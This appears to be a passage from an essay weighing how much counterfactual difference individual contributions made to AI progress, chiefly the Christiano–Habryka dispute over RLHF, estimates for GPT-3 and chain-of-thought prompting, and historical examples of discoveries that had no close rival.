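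Some AI safety researchers object that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that others would have done the same work. He argued that OpenAI had started on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that somebody would have developed it once it did. He credited ChatGPT to John Schulman's team, and thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and done something equally good. He also thought RLHF had close substitutes, such as training a model to imitate good answers. He expected that if companies had never adopted RLHF, it would have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

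Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in his replies to the post. He wrote that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF system, and that it had many of the same people. He also did not count Schulman as an independent rival, because Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if somebody had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team elsewhere that would have existed without Christiano.

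The closest example of independent work is DeepMind's GopherCite, a model that learned from human ratings and came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind by then and could have taken the idea with him.

Habryka also recalled that people defending RLHF research had earlier argued that it might well not happen without them, which would be hard to reconcile with later claiming that the work was inevitable. He said he might be misremembering his conversations with Christiano, who replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually.

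They also disagreed about substitutes, and two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning to train text-davinci-003 to score well on a model of human ratings. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. The first model also relied on human ratings, so the comparison suggests how much would have been lost without the reinforcement learning, but not without all research on human feedback.

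Habryka's counterexample was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, its disastrous behaviour showed that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney is a single case and its training method is unknown, so it can't settle whether RLHF made the difference.

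### Figures in days and weeks

Christiano and Habryka estimated delays to powerful AI, not to RLHF. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of three years is 3.3 days). He guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because of the investment it attracted. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

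These figures estimate the delay to AI progress as a whole, not to the technique itself. If the world lacks a technique for one year, and its absence slows AI progress by 1%, the overall delay is 3.7 days. Lacking it for five years causes the same delay if its absence slows progress by only 0.2%. Christiano's estimate of a few days could therefore describe a technique that somebody else was about to find, or one that would have taken years to find but mattered little.

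His comments imply a rough date for wide adoption. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and he thought they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. By his estimate, public awareness would have come at most that much later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT but had released GPT-4 on the same date in an equally convenient form.

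In another discussion, Habryka ranked WebGPT among the work that had done most to shorten the time to powerful AI. He did not estimate when a similar system would have appeared without it, but publication dates set some limits. Facebook had published a model trained to write search queries five months before WebGPT, so that ability would not have been delayed. LaMDA, which could search several times before answering, came five weeks after WebGPT and was probably independent. Without WebGPT, repeated searching would therefore have arrived at most about five weeks later, if Google had kept to the same schedule. These dates don't limit the possible delay for WebGPT's browser, because the other two systems could not navigate pages.

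### How far the testimony can be checked

Christiano knew OpenAI's plans and many of the people involved, which makes his judgement valuable. But he was defending his own work, and Habryka had been arguing against such research for two years. Outsiders can check some of their claims, such as whether rival RLHF teams existed and where their members had worked. They can also look up what people wrote about RLHF before ChatGPT, which is better evidence than later recollections. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Christiano's work, so outsiders can't check his estimate of a few days in the same way.

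His forecasts for his own projects suggest how uncertain these judgements are. In 2017 he aimed to finish a language-model version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and a more advanced prototype around the end of that year. He now says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. His estimates of when others would have done the same work are probably no more accurate. If he was similarly optimistic about them, they would have taken longer than he supposed.

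### An estimate for GPT-3

Cottier, who studied how language models spread between organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated a date for one particular advance. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), he asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, just before OpenAI published it in May 2020. He combined three answers:

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
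|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computation used for training | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for models with ten times the average | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's judgement | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months, and Cottier was 90% confident that the answer was between 5 and 17 months. The third answer is based on an offhand remark, and Cottier acknowledged that the first method probably gives too late a date, because the largest models use far more computation than average. Without the first method, the average falls to about 5 months.

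These figures measure how surprising GPT-3 was, which is not quite the same as how much later it would have arrived without OpenAI. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of the same research, estimates that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, another team would have taken six months to discover either a model with the same capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. The 90% range is 1 to 18 months.

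DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Irving told Cottier that people on the Gopher project had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind might therefore have needed more than seven months without GPT-3.

Other stages took longer. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came two years after the original and let many outside researchers download such a model. According to Cottier, public interest in GPT-3 surged after people posted examples of what it could do on Twitter, not when the paper came out.

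### Discoveries that may have had no close rival

In 2024 a LessWrong discussion, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, began with a request for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Its author argued that researchers who want their work to make a difference should study these rather than the famous cases of simultaneous discovery.

Such cases are hard to confirm. One participant argued that general relativity was well ahead of its time, because the only people who came close, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, had arguably been influenced by Einstein's unfinished work. Another had struck it off a list of candidates, believing that it had several independent discoverers. The vulcanisation of rubber is a stronger candidate. A participant said that Goodyear had worked on it alone for decades and that Hancock was apparently copying him.

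Another answer suggested that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may not have published his main ideas much sooner than others would have. Unusually, he opened a field and largely completed it himself, which normally takes five to ten people five to twenty years. If that is right, losing Shannon would have delayed the ideas slightly and a usable theory much more.

One participant pointed out a difficulty with all such claims. Showing that a discovery had no close rival is easiest when everyone ignored it for a long time, as they did Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. But Mendel's work influenced almost nobody before several scientists rediscovered those laws. When scientists accept a discovery quickly, the field may have been ready for it, and rivals may have stopped before publishing. These answers came mostly from memory, and some came from AI chatbots, whose lists the poster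 called quite unreliable. They are useful suggestions for historians to investigate, but they don't give a typical delay.

### Chain-of-thought prompting without Wei's paper

The history of chain-of-thought prompting is documented in enough detail for a worked example, though the result is only an illustration. Suppose Wei and colleagues had never published their January 2022 paper, but everything before it had happened as it did. GPT-3 users had posted the idea in July 2020 and could already use it, so only a convincing demonstration would have been missing.

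A low estimate of the delay is two months. It assumes that another team would have built on the scratchpad paper, which came out two months before Wei's, and published at the end of March 2022. Judging by Kojima's quick follow-up, the experiments need not have taken long.

The delay could have been long if the earlier neglect had continued. The users' posts had been public for 18 months without leading to a broad controlled test, and another 18 months would have put the demonstration in July 2023. A wait of this length is plausible. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and Wei's, and takes the case as a sign that a public model can be much more capable than people realise. Some users, though, had noticed within two months of the GPT-3 paper.

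The range of 2 to 18 months depends almost entirely on whether a demonstration had become more likely since 2020. The short delay assumes that scratchpads, better models and the GSM8K problems had made one almost certain. The long delay assumes that they had made no difference. If p is the probability that the first assumption is right, the expected delay in months is

2p + 18(1 − p)

| Probability of the first assumption | Expected delay |
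|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 10 months |
| 10% | 16.4 months |

The publication record does not give a value for p. A high value seems more reasonable because better models and tests had only recently become available, although nobody is known to have shown the effect in 2020 using the older MultiArith test.

The estimated delay also depends on who is missing. If Wei's co-authors had never worked at Google, the scratchpad paper would also have lost one of its authors, and the two-month estimate would be harder to defend.

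### Losing a shared precursor

Chain-of-thought prompting also needed a large language model, and a late model can delay a technique longer than the loss of one team that used it. Suppose a company releases a new model, and five teams publish the same technique 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months later. Without the first team, the technique would arrive one month later. If the company released the model a year later, all five teams would publish a year later, still a month apart.

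The gaps between the five papers are good evidence that any one of the five teams was replaceable. They cannot show that the model was replaceable, because they would be the same whether a competitor had a similar model almost ready or nobody else would have built one for ten years.

The LessWrong discussion includes an example from biology. Scientists found green fluorescent protein while studying how jellyfish produce light, which was not a popular subject. According to one participant, several laboratories later tried the protein at the same time as a visible marker for other proteins in cells. Losing one of those laboratories would probably have made little difference. Without the jellyfish research, all of them would have had to find the protein themselves or make do with another marker.

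To judge whether a precursor was replaceable, a historian has to look for independent versions of it. For chain-of-thought prompting, Wei's team used Google's LaMDA, while the early users had GPT-3. These two models may not have been independent. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at both Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. If so, removing GPT-3 would have delayed Google's researchers too, though probably by less than it would have delayed people who had no other large model.

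Both models were transformers, and no other group is known to have developed the same architecture independently. According to Christiano, he and Alec Radford tried RLHF in mid-2017 on a language model with an older, recurrent design, and the results did not look promising enough to pursue on a larger scale. Without the transformer, RLHF for language models might have been delayed, however many people had the idea. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single early prototype that may have failed for other reasons, such as its size.

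A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a delay to one discovery can delay everything after it. If important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. This is true only when the one before is all that holds up each discovery. Releasing GPT-3 in 2019 would not have brought GSM8K forward, so Wei's paper might not have come out any sooner.

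### What makes a delay long

Losing one contributor is likely to cause a long delay if few teams have the necessary computing power. In the race model, losing one of two equal teams delays the result far more than losing one of ten. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory working alone had built a publicly known model like GPT-3 in the two years after it. The developers were companies that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, sometimes with academic or state partners.

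Falling costs limit how long one missing contributor can delay a technique. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computation for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B two years later. A team that could afford only $6 million would eventually have been able to build such a model. But costs fell partly because other developers published tools and advice for training large models, and some of that work might have come later if GPT-3 had come later.

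Even well-funded labs can be slow to develop a technique if its value is hard to see in advance. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they didn't realise how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. Similarly, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought RLHF was impractical because it relied on expensive human judgements. This weakens his claim that others would have done the work, at least for the early years. Once companies were selling language models, many people had a reason to try RLHF.

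Christiano's argument depends on that commercial demand. It implies that somebody would have developed RLHF around the time companies needed it, regardless of who had worked on it before. A late start could still have delayed products, because OpenAI took about two years to get from its first RLHF project to a version for language models.

Some results have no customers waiting and nobody paid to look for them, like the fragile ideas Clancy describes. In the 1940s the geneticist Barbara McClintock found that some genes in maize change position, and most of her colleagues dismissed the idea. According to an account in the LessWrong discussion, she could continue because the Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post with no teaching and no need to win grants from sceptical colleagues. Molecular biologists confirmed her finding in the 1960s and 1970s.
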